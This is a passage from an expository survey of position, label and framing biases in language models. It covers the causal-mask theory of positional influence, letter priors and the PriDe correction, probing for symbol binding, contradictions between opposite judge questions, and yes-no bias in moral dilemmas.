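Wu and colleagues prove that this happens much more generally. If the model's weights stay within fixed bounds, the first token's share of the influence on every later token approaches 100 percent as the number of layers grows. Tracing the influence backwards helps show why. Each step leads to the same token or an earlier one. The first token can attend only to itself, so a path that reaches it stays there. Every path has some chance of reaching it at each step, because a token gives itself and every earlier token an attention weight above zero.

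*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives the exact curve for long prompts with equal weights. If *x* is a token's position as a fraction of the prompt and *H* is the number of layers, the density of influence is (ln 1/*x*)^(*H*−1) / (*H*−1)!. With one layer, the density is 1 at every position, so none has an advantage. With two layers, it falls from about 2.3 at *x* = 0.1 to 0.7 at *x* = 0.5 and 0.1 at *x* = 0.9.

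Positional encodings have the opposite effect. They tell a transformer how far apart two tokens are, and the common kinds reduce the weight of distant tokens. In one version, the weight shrinks by a factor of e^(−*m*) per token of distance, where *m* sets the strength. Wu and colleagues show that after *t* layers, the total influence of a token *x* places back is roughly proportional to C(*t*+*x*, *x*) · e^(−*mx*). The first factor counts the routes by which influence can travel that distance, and the second is the penalty for distance. The product peaks at *x* = *t*/(e^*m* − 1), so the peak moves towards the start with more layers and towards the end with a stronger penalty. With *m* = 0.5, the most influential token is about 15 places back after 10 layers and about 31 places back after 20.

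Wu and colleagues trained small networks to find a matching item in a list. As the theory predicts, deeper networks favoured earlier items more, and positional encodings weakened the preference. In large trained models, however, influence does not concentrate entirely on the first token. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, attribute the difference to residual connections, which add the result of attention to each token's existing content and so preserve more of the recent tokens. When the calculation includes these connections, the predicted influence is often U-shaped, high at both ends of the prompt and low in the middle. Including them also reduces the theory's average error against measurements on trained models from 0.62 to 0.09.

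These theories explain which parts of a prompt most influence the model's output, but not which option it will choose. Yin and colleagues explicitly treat the two as different biases. The causal mask most favours the first token in the whole prompt, which usually belongs to the instructions and not to the first option. In the colour task, the two names were a few tokens apart, so they would have had similar influence if influence varied smoothly across the prompt. Yet GPT-4o-mini chose the first of its best colours 98 percent of the time.

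The theories also don't predict when a model will favour the last option. GPT-4o-mini chose the first of two strong résumés but the second of two weak ones, although its layers, mask and encodings were the same in both cases. Perhaps the first résumé has more influence in both cases, which would help a strong résumé and hurt a weak one. That would fit these results, but it would not explain why GPT-4o-mini sometimes favoured the middle of three options.

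Training may determine position preferences that the architecture does not. Wu and colleagues trained networks on lists in which the matching item was always at one end or the other. Networks with positional encodings learned to favour both ends, while those with a causal mask and no positional encoding favoured only the start.

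## Labels: choosing an option because of its letter or symbol

The exam experiment in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* could not separate order bias from label bias (a preference for the letter, number or symbol itself), because every question had A at the top and D at the bottom.

### Two biases in one measurement

Suppose a model favours both the first place and the letter A. With two options, place and letter can combine in four ways.

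| | Labelled A | Labelled B |
|---|---|---|
| Listed first | Gains from both biases | Gains from order bias only |
| Listed second | Gains from label bias only | Gains from neither |

If A always comes first, only the top-left and bottom-right cells occur, so the share of A answers depends on the two biases added together. Neither asking more questions nor swapping the texts under fixed letters fills the other two cells.

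In *PageRecall* (2026), a project on answering questions from scientific literature, the system chose D for 22 of 50 questions, about twice as often as expected by chance. D was also the last option. The developers then asked each question with its answer texts in three different arrangements and took a majority vote. That can weaken the combined bias toward the letter and the position, but it can't show which one affected the answers.

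Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, randomised letters and positions separately to tell label bias from position bias. They found both biases on most survey questions, but label bias was more common, and the preference for A tended to be stronger than the preference for first place, especially in small models. By contrast, *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) tested lists of up to 160 numbered candidates and found that most models favoured the early ones. Similar trends persisted when the numbering was reversed, so order was the main cause in these very long lists.

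### A prior over letters

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, proposed that a model gives some letters a higher prior (the probability before any evidence) than others, whatever answers they label. They gave Meta's llama-30B 1,000 exam questions with the right answers spread evenly over four letters. It chose A for 34.6 percent and D for 15.8 percent. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose C most often, at 32.3 percent.

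To separate the effect of an option's letter from that of its position, they measured a model's accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer was labeled A, B, C or D, and took the standard deviation of the four percentages. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, the standard deviation was 5.5 points. Shuffling the letters, so that the list might run B, D, A, C, removes the link between letter and position but preserves any preference for a letter. This reduced the standard deviation only slightly, to 5.1. Removing the letters and asking for the text of the answer reduced it to 1.0.

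The second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing the letters also changes what the model has to write. The shuffling test avoids that problem, although the odd lettering cut accuracy from 67.2 to 63.9 percent. Without letters, the imbalance was small in GPT-3.5 Turbo, still pronounced in llama-30B, and slightly larger than with letters in two Llama 2 models.

Zheng and colleagues found that models of one family, trained on the same text, did not consistently favour the same letter. This suggests that the prior does not simply reflect how often each letter appears in the training text. *Look at the Text* (2024) objects that this line of research examines only the first token of the answer, and that a model's written answer may be less sensitive to changes in the prompt.

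### Estimating the prior and dividing it out

Zheng and colleagues also devised a correction, PriDe. It assumes that the probability of a letter is proportional to the prior for that letter times the model's belief in the option it labels. Suppose the prior favours A over B by 3 to 1, and the model believes "heat" over "light" by 2 to 1. An experimenter sees neither number, only these results:

| Arrangement | Probability of A | Probability of B | Ratio of A to B |
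|---|---|---|---|
| A: heat, B: light | 86% | 14% | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| A: light, B: heat | 60% | 40% | 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 |

The model answers A both times. Multiplying the two ratios cancels the belief about heat, which helped A once and B once. The product is 9, and its square root is the prior ratio, 3 to 1, or 75 percent for A and 25 percent for B. With four options, four rotations of the list put each option under each letter once. The prior is then the geometric mean of each letter's probabilities across the rotations, rescaled to add up to 1.

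PriDe does this for a small sample of questions, say 5 percent, and averages the priors. It then runs each remaining question once and divides the model's probabilities by the average prior. If the model gives A 60 percent and B 40 on the next question, the corrected scores are 60/75 = 0.8 and 40/25 = 1.6, or 33 and 67 percent after rescaling, so the answer changes to B. The method needs no answer key, and a four-option exam takes about 1.15 runs per question instead of four.

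However, a successful correction does not prove label bias. The label A stays in first place throughout the rotations, so the estimated prior also includes any preference for first place, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge.

PriDe also applies the same prior to every question. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) shows why this may not be enough. It reports asking Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, which type of energy a radiator gives off, with the options heat, light, solar and electrical rotated. The model answered A all four times. In the three orders where A was wrong, A beat "heat" by 56 to 44 twice and by 68 to 32 once. Correcting the two closer answers takes a prior that favours A over the letter for "heat" by about 1.3 to 1, and correcting the other takes about 2.1 to 1. A prior of 1.5 to 1 would fix two answers and leave the third wrong, so the question would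 still count towards the flip rate.

Their results for 41 open models fit this picture. On questions with at least three options, moving all the right answers from letter to letter changed accuracy by 16.7 points on average, and PriDe reduced this to 9.6. But the flip rate hardly changed. PriDe made the answers that did change fall more evenly on the letters, without making many of them stable. (How this compares with averaging over several orders is a separate matter.)

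Dividing out a preference can also discard some of what a model knows. Zhang (2026), in *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions*, estimated how strongly four models favoured particular answer texts across a set of questions about images. The models favoured the answers that were more often right, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.86, and dividing out the preference reduced each model's number of correct answers by between 2 and 15. PriDe guards against this by rotating the options.

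The newest models may have little letter bias to correct, at least on exam questions. Ok and colleagues tested three closed models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, on 535 MMLU questions and detected no uneven use of letters in any of them, though their test was conservative. GPT-6.1 Sol changed 1.6 percent of its answers when the options were reordered and 1.7 percent when it was asked twice in the same order. GPT-6 Luna changed 21.0 percent when the options were reordered and 16.8 percent in the same order, so order had some effect on its answers.

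### Choosing an option, then its symbol

PriDe works on the model's output and does not explain how the model gets from an option to a letter. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, looked for that step inside two small models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They used 2,365 school science questions and 100 trivial ones, such as what colour an object is when the prompt has just said it is white. Every prompt listed four options and ended with "Answer: (", so the next token should be a letter.

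At each layer, a model represents every token as a long list of numbers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from a weighted sum of those numbers, in this case which of the four options is the winner. If it succeeds on new questions, the information is present at that token and layer. Wong and colleagues found that probes could identify the winner in the middle layers at the line break after the last option, but at the tokens of "Answer: (" they could do so reliably only in later layers.

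With ordinary lettering, though, "the third option" and "C" always coincide, so the probes could have been detecting either. The researchers therefore reassigned the letters at random, left the texts in order, and applied the same probes without retraining them. Suppose the labels run C, A, D, B and the second option is right. A probe for place should still indicate the second option, and a probe for letters should indicate A. At the line break, the probes' predictions matched the winning option's place rather than its letter. In late layers at the answer tokens, they matched its letter instead. This suggests that the model first selects an option by its content and represents it by its place in the list, and only later connects it to a symbol, a step called symbol binding.

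A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. Wong and colleagues tested whether the model uses it with activation patching. They ran two versions of a prompt with different correct letters, copied part of the internal state from the first run into the second, and measured how far this restored the first run's answer, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (full restoration). Copying the signal for the winner had a negligible effect at the line break and a strong effect at the final bracket. So a probe can read the early signal, but that signal does not directly control the letter.

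A different early signal did affect the answer. After each option, a second kind of probe could detect whether that option was the right one. When the two prompts differed only in their letters, copying this signal between options with the same letter restored 0.87 of the original answer in Llama and 0.45 in Qwen. Copying it between options with the same text did almost nothing. Wong and colleagues conclude that the signal is partly tied to the symbol, which would make the stages less distinct. But the option with the same text was already the right one in both prompts, so copying the signal between them could change little.

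If the account is correct, order bias could enter while the model compares the options, and label bias during symbol binding. Label bias would then make the model give the wrong letter after selecting the right option. For the radiator question, a probe at the line break would detect "heat" in all four orders, even though the model answered A each time. Wong and colleagues did not test this or measure either bias, so it remains a hypothesis.

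The boundary may also differ between models. Reassigning the letters substantially changed how Qwen3-8B represented the labels, whereas Llama's representations depended more on their order in the list, so letters might affect Qwen earlier. Both models are small and had to answer easy questions immediately. A thinking model may connect options and letters many times before it answers.

### Rare labels, and no labels

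Rare or meaningless labels could reduce a bias caused by a prior over familiar letters, because a model is less likely to favor one such label over another. In GPT-4, however, symbols weakened the label bias but strengthened the order bias, which Brucks and Toubia attribute to a greater reliance on position.

The same result can occur even if the attraction of first place stays constant. Suppose two options are equally good, the label B adds 2 points to an option's score, the label C adds nothing, and first place adds 1 point. B wins 3 to 0 when it comes first and 2 to 1 when it comes second. Over both orders, the model picks the first option half the time, so it appears to have no order bias. With labels that add nothing, it would pick the first option every time. A model that shows no order bias with one set of labels may therefore still have one that is masked by a stronger label bias.

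New labels may also bring preferences of their own. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) notes that the prior account predicts only that the preference should move when the label tokens change, not that it should disappear. When Zheng and colleagues replaced A to D with the numbers 1 to 4, GPT-3.5 Turbo's imbalance on MMLU fell from 5.5 to 3.8 points, but lower-case letters raised it to 6.8. In a more extreme case, Cohere's Command model chose the meaningless label RV almost every time.

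A nonsense word can change a model's answers even when it does not label an option. In *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Li and Liu (2026) put a false statement of the answer before each of 500 exam questions. Llama-3-8B gave the false answer 73.4 percent of the time when the statement had no heading, and 88.4 percent when the heading was the invented word "Zorple:".

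Removing labels eliminates label bias by definition, but not order bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models, which score answers during the training of other models, and listed the options in a sentence without letters. Every model still had a position bias. Zheng and colleagues also found that removing the letters usually lowered accuracy, because the researchers then had to compare the probabilities the model assigned to each option's text.

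*Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (May 2026) tested ten models on writing multiple-choice questions. Removing the option labels raised the odds that the correct answer came first by 76 percent overall, and the increase was significant in nine of the models. DeepSeek-Reasoner put 28.5 percent of correct answers first with labels and 55.2 percent without them. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which put about 11 percent first in both cases and, without labels, put nearly half third. For Gemini 3 Pro, removing the labels raised the share from 13.4 to 23.9 percent, which brought it closer to the 25 percent of an even spread.

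## Framing: equivalent questions that get different answers

Unlike reordering or relabelling a list of options, rewording a question can slightly change its meaning. A changed answer counts as a framing effect only if the wordings are logically equivalent, so researchers need to check that they are.

In equivalence framing, the facts stay the same and only the words differ, as when a doctor says either that 80 percent of patients survive or that 20 percent die. "Framing" can also mean emphasis framing, in which the speaker stresses different facts. For example, one leaflet about a new road might describe the shorter journeys and another the noise. People who read different leaflets have learned different things, so it isn't inconsistent for them to vote differently.

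### When two wordings are equivalent

Two statements are logically equivalent if neither can be true without the other. For yes-or-no questions, the test is whether they must always get opposite answers. "Is this text toxic?" and "Is this text non-toxic?" meet this test. Someone who is undecided about a moral dilemma can answer no to both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?", so they are not equivalent.

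The "closer" and "farther" prompts in Brucks and Toubia's experiment are equivalent if closeness is a single quantity, like distance on a map, because B is then closer than C exactly when C is farther than B, except in ties. They may not be equivalent if the model weighs shared features differently for the two questions, as Tversky and Gati suggest people do. The prompt did not specify which sense of closeness GPT-4 should use.

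Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, give "A is better than B" and "B is worse than A" as an example of equivalent wordings, which they are. But they also treat "men are more rational than women" and "women are more emotional than men" as two framings of one stereotype. These aren't equivalent, because one person can be both more rational and more emotional than another. Each statement implies the other only if we assume that reason and emotion are opposites, and that assumption is arguably part of the stereotype.

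Whether gain and loss framings are equivalent is more contested. In the disease problem, "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" describe the same outcome if both numbers are exact. Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, argues that many readers take them as minimums. On that reading, the first description means that at least 200 people will be saved, and the second means that at most 200 will be. The sure program is then better under the first description, so it can make sense to choose it in that version and gamble in the other.

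Mandel gave people a similar problem and then asked how they had read the number. Of the participants, 64 percent had read it as "at least", 30 percent as "exactly" and 6 percent as "at most", and the framing effect appeared only among those who had read "at least". However, they reported their reading after choosing, so some may have picked the reading that fitted their choice. When Mandel completed the description of each sure option, for example by adding that 400 people will not be saved, the effect disappeared. The added wording reduced the ambiguity, making "at least" readings much rarer, but it also removed the one-sided description by telling everyone about both the survivors and the deaths.

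Adding only the word "exactly" is a cleaner test. In Mandel's data, this halved the gap between the frames from 32 percentage points to 16, but the reduction was not statistically significant. In *Exactly* (Joe and Leif, 2013), the psychologists Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson repeated the test with about 98 people per group instead of about 38, and found a strong framing effect despite the word. The "at least" reading therefore probably explains only part of the effect in people, if any.

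### What a speaker's choice of words gives away

A different objection accepts that the wordings are logically equivalent and denies that this is enough. Sher and McKenzie (2006) argue roughly as follows:

1. A listener who learns a fact from a speaker also learns which words the speaker chose.
2. Speakers do not choose between equivalent wordings at random. Their choice depends partly on what else they know or think about the subject.
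3. The choice of words is therefore evidence about those other things.
4. If those things matter to the decision, a rational listener will take them into account.
5. So a rational listener may respond differently to two logically equivalent wordings.

They conclude that a changed answer counts as irrational only if the wordings are information equivalent, meaning that a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from which wording the speaker uses.

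An experiment in Sher and McKenzie's *Framing Effects and Rationality* tested whether speakers choose this way. Participants rolled a die six times and described the result. Some had a die with one black side and five white ones, and others had the reverse. When each colour had come up three times, 83 percent of those with one black side described the result by the number of black rolls, compared with 36 percent of those with five black sides. People tended to mention the colour that had come up more often than expected.

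A listener can therefore use the speaker's choice of colour to infer which colour was probably rare, so two descriptions of the same rolls can justify different beliefs about the die. If both dice are equally likely and the remaining participants all described the white rolls, the probability that black was the rare colour is 83/(83 + 36), or about 70 percent, after hearing "black three times out of six". After hearing "white three times out of six", it is 17/(17 + 64), or about 21 percent.

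Listeners seem to make such inferences, which can produce a framing effect. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, describe an experiment in which people rated a basketball player more highly when told he "made 40% of shots" than when told he "missed 60% of shots". People who read "made" also tended to guess that typical players make fewer shots. A new group saw both percentages, together with an earlier participant's guess about typical players. They rated the player more highly if the guess came from someone who had read "made", although nobody had framed the player's record for them. Participants who knew a lot about basketball, and so had less need to guess, showed a much smaller framing effect.

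The argument is weaker for the disease problem. Both programs are described in the same frame, so the wording would have to reveal something that favours one program over the other, and McKenzie and colleagues say that nobody has established this. For such choices they offer a separate defence, which is that a rational person's preferences may be incomplete. Suppose a tenant thinks that one point of quiet is worth between two and three points of light. A flat with 5 for quiet and 5 for light beats one with 4 and 6. But the tenant can't rank the first flat against one with 4 and 7.5, and still can't if the 7.5 rises to 7.6. If the two flats were equally good, as two hotel rooms might be, the smallest improvement to either would settle the choice. When the tenant can't rank two flats and the frame determines which one they pick, neither choice is a mistake.

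### How far this applies to a language model

People choose their words for reasons, so a model trained to predict their text can learn what tends to go with each wording. If a prompt gives a treatment's death rate, for example, the model might well predict that the treatment is worse than usual. The three experiments below did not test for this, although the basketball experiment would be easy to repeat with a model.

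But information leakage is a weaker justification for framing effects in a typical test of prompts than in conversation. A researcher who runs the same 1,000 texts through two wordings has not chosen either wording with a particular text in mind, so the wording contains no information about that text. The model usually has no evidence of this, and neither do most human participants, so its answer may be a reasonable inference and still be an artifact of the method. On a question of fact, such as whether a text is toxic, contradictory answers can't both be right, whatever the model inferred about the person asking.

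Different answers are also easier to justify when the prompt leaves out something relevant, such as how other treatments perform. If the prompt contains all the text the model has to judge, the wording adds less information, though it might still suggest what the user suspects or how strict a standard the user wants.

### Opposite questions about the same text

In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models pairs of opposite yes-or-no questions. The models judged whether answers were truthful, texts were toxic and sentences were grammatical (1,000 of each), and whether 300 responses gave concrete help towards a prohibited goal (a "jailbreak"). The prompts asked for a one-sentence reason before the answer, and the temperature was 0 wherever the researchers could set it. A model contradicted itself if it said yes to both questions or no to both. The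 table gives the percentage of contradictory pairs for seven of the models.

| Model | Truthfulness | Jailbreak | Toxicity | Grammar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 59.4 | 80.1 | 34.2 | 91.6 | 66.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 17.8 | 12.7 | 70.9 | 4.3 | 26.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 7.4 | 7.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.3 | 11.0 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o | 8.5 | 10.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 | 7.6 |
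| GPT-5-mini | 6.1 | 6.7 | 3.2 | 6.8 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5 | 5.6 | 10.7 | 2.1 | 4.7 | 5.8 |

All 14 models contradicted themselves on some pairs. Large models did so far less often than the smallest ones, but the rate did not fall steadily with size. Qwen 2.5 14B contradicted itself on 70.9 percent of the toxicity pairs, compared with 5.7 percent for the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B. Randomness explains little of this in GPT-5-mini, the one model that Hwang and colleagues checked. Across three runs on identical prompts, its answers differed in only 0.8 percent of cases.

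When the models contradicted themselves, the Llama models leaned towards yes and the OpenAI models towards no. The leaning looks tiny in the published scores (−1.38 percentage points for GPT-5), partly because the score is half the difference between the share of pairs answered yes twice and the share answered no twice. Combined with the error rates, GPT-5's score implies that it said no to both questions in about 3.7 percent of all pairs and yes to both in about 1.0 percent.

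The four pairs of questions are not equally good opposites. "Toxic" and "non-toxic" are good opposites, as are "grammatically correct" and "grammatically incorrect". The truthfulness pair is more ambiguous because one question asks "is the ANSWER not truthful", and in English "no" can mean either that the answer is not truthful or that it is. Hwang and colleagues counted "no" only as meaning that the answer is truthful, so a model that consistently judged an answer false could appear to contradict itself.

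The jailbreak questions ask whether a response provided "actionable, concrete guidance" or avoided it. These are close to opposites, but "concrete" has no sharp boundary. GPT-5 answered yes to both questions about one description of a violent video game. It explained one answer by saying that the response outlined specific design elements, and the other by saying that it was only high-level. The model may have applied a different threshold each time. A company using the model as a safety filter would still have a problem, because its verdict on that response would depend on how an engineer phrased the question.

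The toxicity and grammar columns are therefore the best measure of the framing effect itself. On these, the three OpenAI models in the table contradicted themselves on 2 to 7 percent of pairs. GPT-5, from August 2025, was among the newest models tested.

### Fairness tests in two frames

A fairness test that uses only one framing can miss a prejudice that appears only under the other. Lim and colleagues define framing disparity as a model's bias score on positively framed questions minus its score on negatively framed ones. They measured it on three benchmarks, mainly with eight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters.

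Each question in the BBQ benchmark follows a short story that leaves out the information needed to answer it. In one story, a man and a woman are the last people left after a party. The negative question asks who was acting irrationally, and the positive question asks who was acting calmly and reasonably. The right answer is always that nobody can tell. A score of 0 means no leaning, and a positive score means that the model's answers follow the stereotype. In a further test of larger models, Llama 3.3 70B scored −0.8 on positive questions about disability and 38.2 on negative ones. Using only the positive questions would have shown almost no bias. For socioeconomic status, all eight of the main models were instead more biased on the positive questions.

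Many BBQ question pairs are not equivalent. In one pair, a question asks which of two people was "not comfortable using the phone", and its counterpart asks who was giving the other person a chance to learn. This matters less here than it would elsewhere, because naming either person is an error for both questions. But the difference between the two scores may come from the behaviours the questions ask about, not only from their tone.

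The second benchmark consists of 52 loaded questions and their reversals, with four paraphrases of each. For example, "Why are males always so logical?" becomes "Why are females always so emotional?" All eight models gave more harmful answers to the positive versions. Lim and colleagues think a stereotype is harder to recognise in a compliment. This is not a framing effect in the strict sense, because the reversed question is about a different group and a different trait.

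The third benchmark asks for decisions about people, such as whether an insurer should approve a claim or whether it should reject it, which are nearly opposite questions. But in at least one published pair, the facts also changed. An applicant for a security clearance has "good character references" in one version and "poor character references" in the other.

Lim and colleagues also tested prompts that instruct a model to avoid bias. On the loaded questions, one such instruction lowered the average rate of harmful answers in all eight models but widened the gap between the frames in four of them. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the average fell from 4.7 to 3.7 percent while the gap grew from 2.6 to 3.6 points. The separate rates, which follow from these figures, show how both can happen:

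| Qwen 2.5 7B, harmful answers (%) | Positive questions | Negative questions |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| With the instruction | 5.5 | 1.9 |

The instruction nearly halved the harmful answers to openly insulting questions, where the stereotype was probably easiest to see, but barely affected the answers to flattering ones.

Their own method, also called DeFrame, has the model answer the question, rewrite it in the opposite frame, write a guideline that fits both versions, and then revise its answer. On BBQ this reduced the framing disparity by 92 percent on average and the bias score by 93 percent. However, the prompt for the guideline recommends "cannot determine" or "unknown" when the evidence is insufficient, which is the correct answer to every BBQ question they used. Some of the improvement may come from this hint, but not all of it, because just asking Llama 3.1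 8B to check its answer for bias, without the hint, reduced the disparity on disability from 12.3 points to 2.1. On the loaded questions, the full method helped some models much more than others, and Mistral 7B's gap only fell from 3.3 points to 2.9.

### A vote on who survives

The largest shifts come from the experiment with the least equivalent wordings. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested models from eight families on a vote between A and B. In one version, a person who chooses A will survive, and a person who chooses B will die if less than 50 percent of people choose B. In the other, those who choose B will die if more than 50 percent choose A, but everyone will survive if more than 50 percent choose B.

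Across all families, models chose B in about 9 percent of answers to the first version and 73 percent of answers to the second. The Llama family went from 11 to 100 percent and Claude from 7 to 97, while Grok only went from 35 to 53. Each model answered each version five times at a temperature of 0.3. The list of models does not match the results (14 DeepSeek models should have given 70 answers per version, but there are only 30), so it is unclear how many separate models each percentage covers. Still, a shift this large in most families is unlikely to be chance.

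Wang and Zhang include a table meant to prove the versions equivalent, but the prompts differ in at least two ways. In the first version, an exact tie is safe for people who choose B, while the second version doesn't cover ties. More importantly, only the second version mentions what happens to other people. Read literally, the first version presents A as safe and B as dangerous, and gives no reason to choose B. Its readers have to work out for themselves that a majority for B would save everyone who chose it, which the second version points out. This difference makes the comparison closer to emphasis framing.

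A voter could reasonably choose A after reading the first text and B after reading the second, even if the two texts were perfectly equivalent. The danger of choosing B depends on how many others choose it, and a voter may assume that the others have read the same text. If the second wording makes people more likely to choose B, B is safer under that wording. A voter who switches may have predicted the other voters correctly.

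## Separating a model's stance from the form of the question

Moral dilemmas have no answer key, so researchers who test a model's moral judgement look for contradictions. In an example from 404 Media, you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. Do you leave the call to help? Do you stay on the call rather than help? Someone who will do one or the other should say yes to one question and no to the other, but language models tend to say no to both.

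### A bias towards "no"

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with people. In the first of four studies, the models and a representative sample of 285 Americans considered 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, and 9 conflicts between self-interest and the common good. The models recommended doing nothing in the moral dilemmas more often than people did. When "yes" means acting, however, a preference for inaction looks the same as a preference for the word "no".

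The second study, with 474 new participants, changed the wording of the questions but not the actions. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the models had both preferences. People's answers shifted somewhat with the wording but showed no general lean towards "no". (An early abstract by Cheung and colleagues says GPT-4o did not have the "no" bias.) The models showed both biases again in everyday conflicts taken from Reddit. In the last study, the chat version of Llama 3.1 had both biases, but the version without chat training and a version trained on data from psychology experiments had neither. The training that turns a model into a chatbot therefore probably introduced the "no" bias, at least in Llama 3.1.

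Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, later gave 20 question pairs of this kind to three newer models, which had to answer without reasoning first. Seven pairs came directly from Cheung and colleagues, and Huang wrote one of the two questions in each of the others. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model answered yes to one question and no to the other, which a consistent model would always do.

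| Model | Instruction ends "yes or no" | Instruction ends "no or yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54 | 52 |

Random yes-or-no answers would be consistent half the time, so even Luna's result is poor. Haiku's result is stranger, because swapping the order of two words in the instruction raised its consistency from 6 to 67 percent. Much of its apparent preference for "no" was therefore a preference for whichever word came second.

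### Two numbers from a pair of answers

Huang's main experiment used the same 20 dilemmas, one of them slightly rewritten. Each pits an action with the better balance of costs and benefits against one that follows a moral rule. In the simplest version, the model reads the story and then a question about the cost-benefit action, which begins either "Do you APPROVE" or "Do you OPPOSE" and is otherwise identical.

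Let *p*₊ be the probability that the model favours the action when "yes" is the answer that favours it, and *p*₋ the same probability when "no" is. Two numbers then summarise the pair:

- *z* = *p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1 measures stance, which is what the model favours once the effects of the form of the question are removed. It runs from −1 (always against the action) to +1 (always for it).
- *b* = *p*₊ − *p*₋ measures the yes-no bias. It is positive if the model leans towards "yes", negative if it leans towards "no", and zero if the form makes no difference.

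Suppose a model answers "yes" 90 percent of the time when asked whether it approves of an action, and "no" 30 percent of the time when asked whether it opposes it. Then *z* is 0.9 + 0.3 − 1 = 0.2, and *b* is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. The model leans slightly towards the action and strongly towards "yes". A researcher would report 90 percent support after asking only the first question, but 30 percent after asking only the second. A model with the same stance and no bias would show 60 percent support on both questions.

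The overall share of "yes" answers is (1 + *b*)/2, which here is 80 percent, the average of 90 percent for "approve" and 70 percent for "oppose". A model that treats the two questions as opposites answers "yes" exactly half the time, regardless of its stance on the action.

A negative *b* might also come from indecision, since an undecided model can truthfully answer no to both questions. The two answers alone can't rule that out.

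### Word, position and verdict

We also can't tell from *b* why the model favors an answer. When a prompt ends "Answer ONLY with yes or no" and the model answers "no", it has chosen the word "no", the second option and the negative verdict all at once. Asking the opposite question doesn't separate these, because "no" is still the second option and the negative verdict.

Huang separated the effects of position, word and verdict in two steps. The first was to print "no or yes" in half the prompts, which separates position from word. The second was to have the model answer with arbitrary labels, as in "A for yes or B for no", which separates the word from the verdict. Huang varied which letter meant yes, which letter came first, and whether the question said "approve" or "oppose", making eight prompts. Across these, a model can favour a letter, a position, or whichever label means yes. Huang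 calls the last of these verdict attachment.

The full experiment tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 configurations, each pairing a model with a reasoning setting. It took about 1.35 million queries at temperature 1. The main results use 18 dilemmas and leave out the two about vets, which some models refused to answer. The table shows three models with reasoning off. All figures are on the scale of *b*, and negative ones mean a pull towards "no", the second position or the letter B.

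| | Sonnet 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answering "yes" or "no"** | | | |
| Total bias when "yes" comes first | −0.91 | −0.74 | −0.08 |
| Part due to the word (and its verdict) | −0.70 | −0.40 | −0.03 |
| Part due to position | −0.21 | −0.33 | −0.05 |
| **Answering "A" or "B"** | | | |
| Verdict | +0.04 | +0.04 | +0.42 |
| Letter | −0.40 | −0.05 | −0.12 |
| Position | −0.08 | −0.15 | −0.07 |

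A total bias of −0.91 means that Sonnet 4.5 said yes only about 5 percent of the time. The bias toward "no" and the bias toward the second option added together, because "no" was the second option. With "no" first, they work against each other, which leaves a bias of about −0.48.

The letters show that indecision was not the main cause. An undecided model should choose the letter for "no" under both questions, just as it would choose the word. Sonnet 4.5 chose the two verdicts about equally often when it answered in letters, so most of the pull came from the word "no" itself. But the letters brought a bias of their own, and the model picked B about 70 percent of the time. (These figures are less secure than the others. Huang could not score about a fifth of this configuration's yes-no answers, and the letter results rest on 11 dilemmas.)

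Luna has the opposite profile. Its yes-no bias is close to zero, so it would pass a test that asks opposite questions. But when it answered in letters, it chose the letter that meant yes about 71 percent of the time, whether the question used "approve" or "oppose". The bias was similar with the labels 1 and 2 (+0.38) and with plus and minus signs (+0.39).

Huang interprets this as a bias that the yes-no test conceals. This would require the word "no" to shift Luna's answers by about 0.45 in one direction and the affirmative verdict to shift them by 0.42 in the other. That is possible, but the calculation holds only if Luna favours the affirmative verdict equally strongly whether it answers in words or letters. Having to translate a verdict into a letter might instead create the preference.

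Another test by Huang weakens the result further. Huang replaced the one-word change from "approve" to "oppose" with two separately worded questions, as Cheung and colleagues had done. Luna's verdict attachment fell to between +0.07 and +0.13, with error margins that include zero, and its yes-no bias grew from −0.08 to −0.35. So Luna's clean score and its hidden bias both depended on the approve/oppose wording. Sonnet 4.5's bias hardly depended on it, going from −0.91 to −0.96.

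Across the 23 configurations, neither a model's release date nor its size predicted which kind of bias it had. Subtracting the same correction for "no" bias from every model's score would therefore make some scores less accurate.

### Why settled questions hide the bias

The form of a question can affect the answer most when two options are nearly equal, as GPT-4's random lists of countries often were. Huang's data let us state this more precisely.

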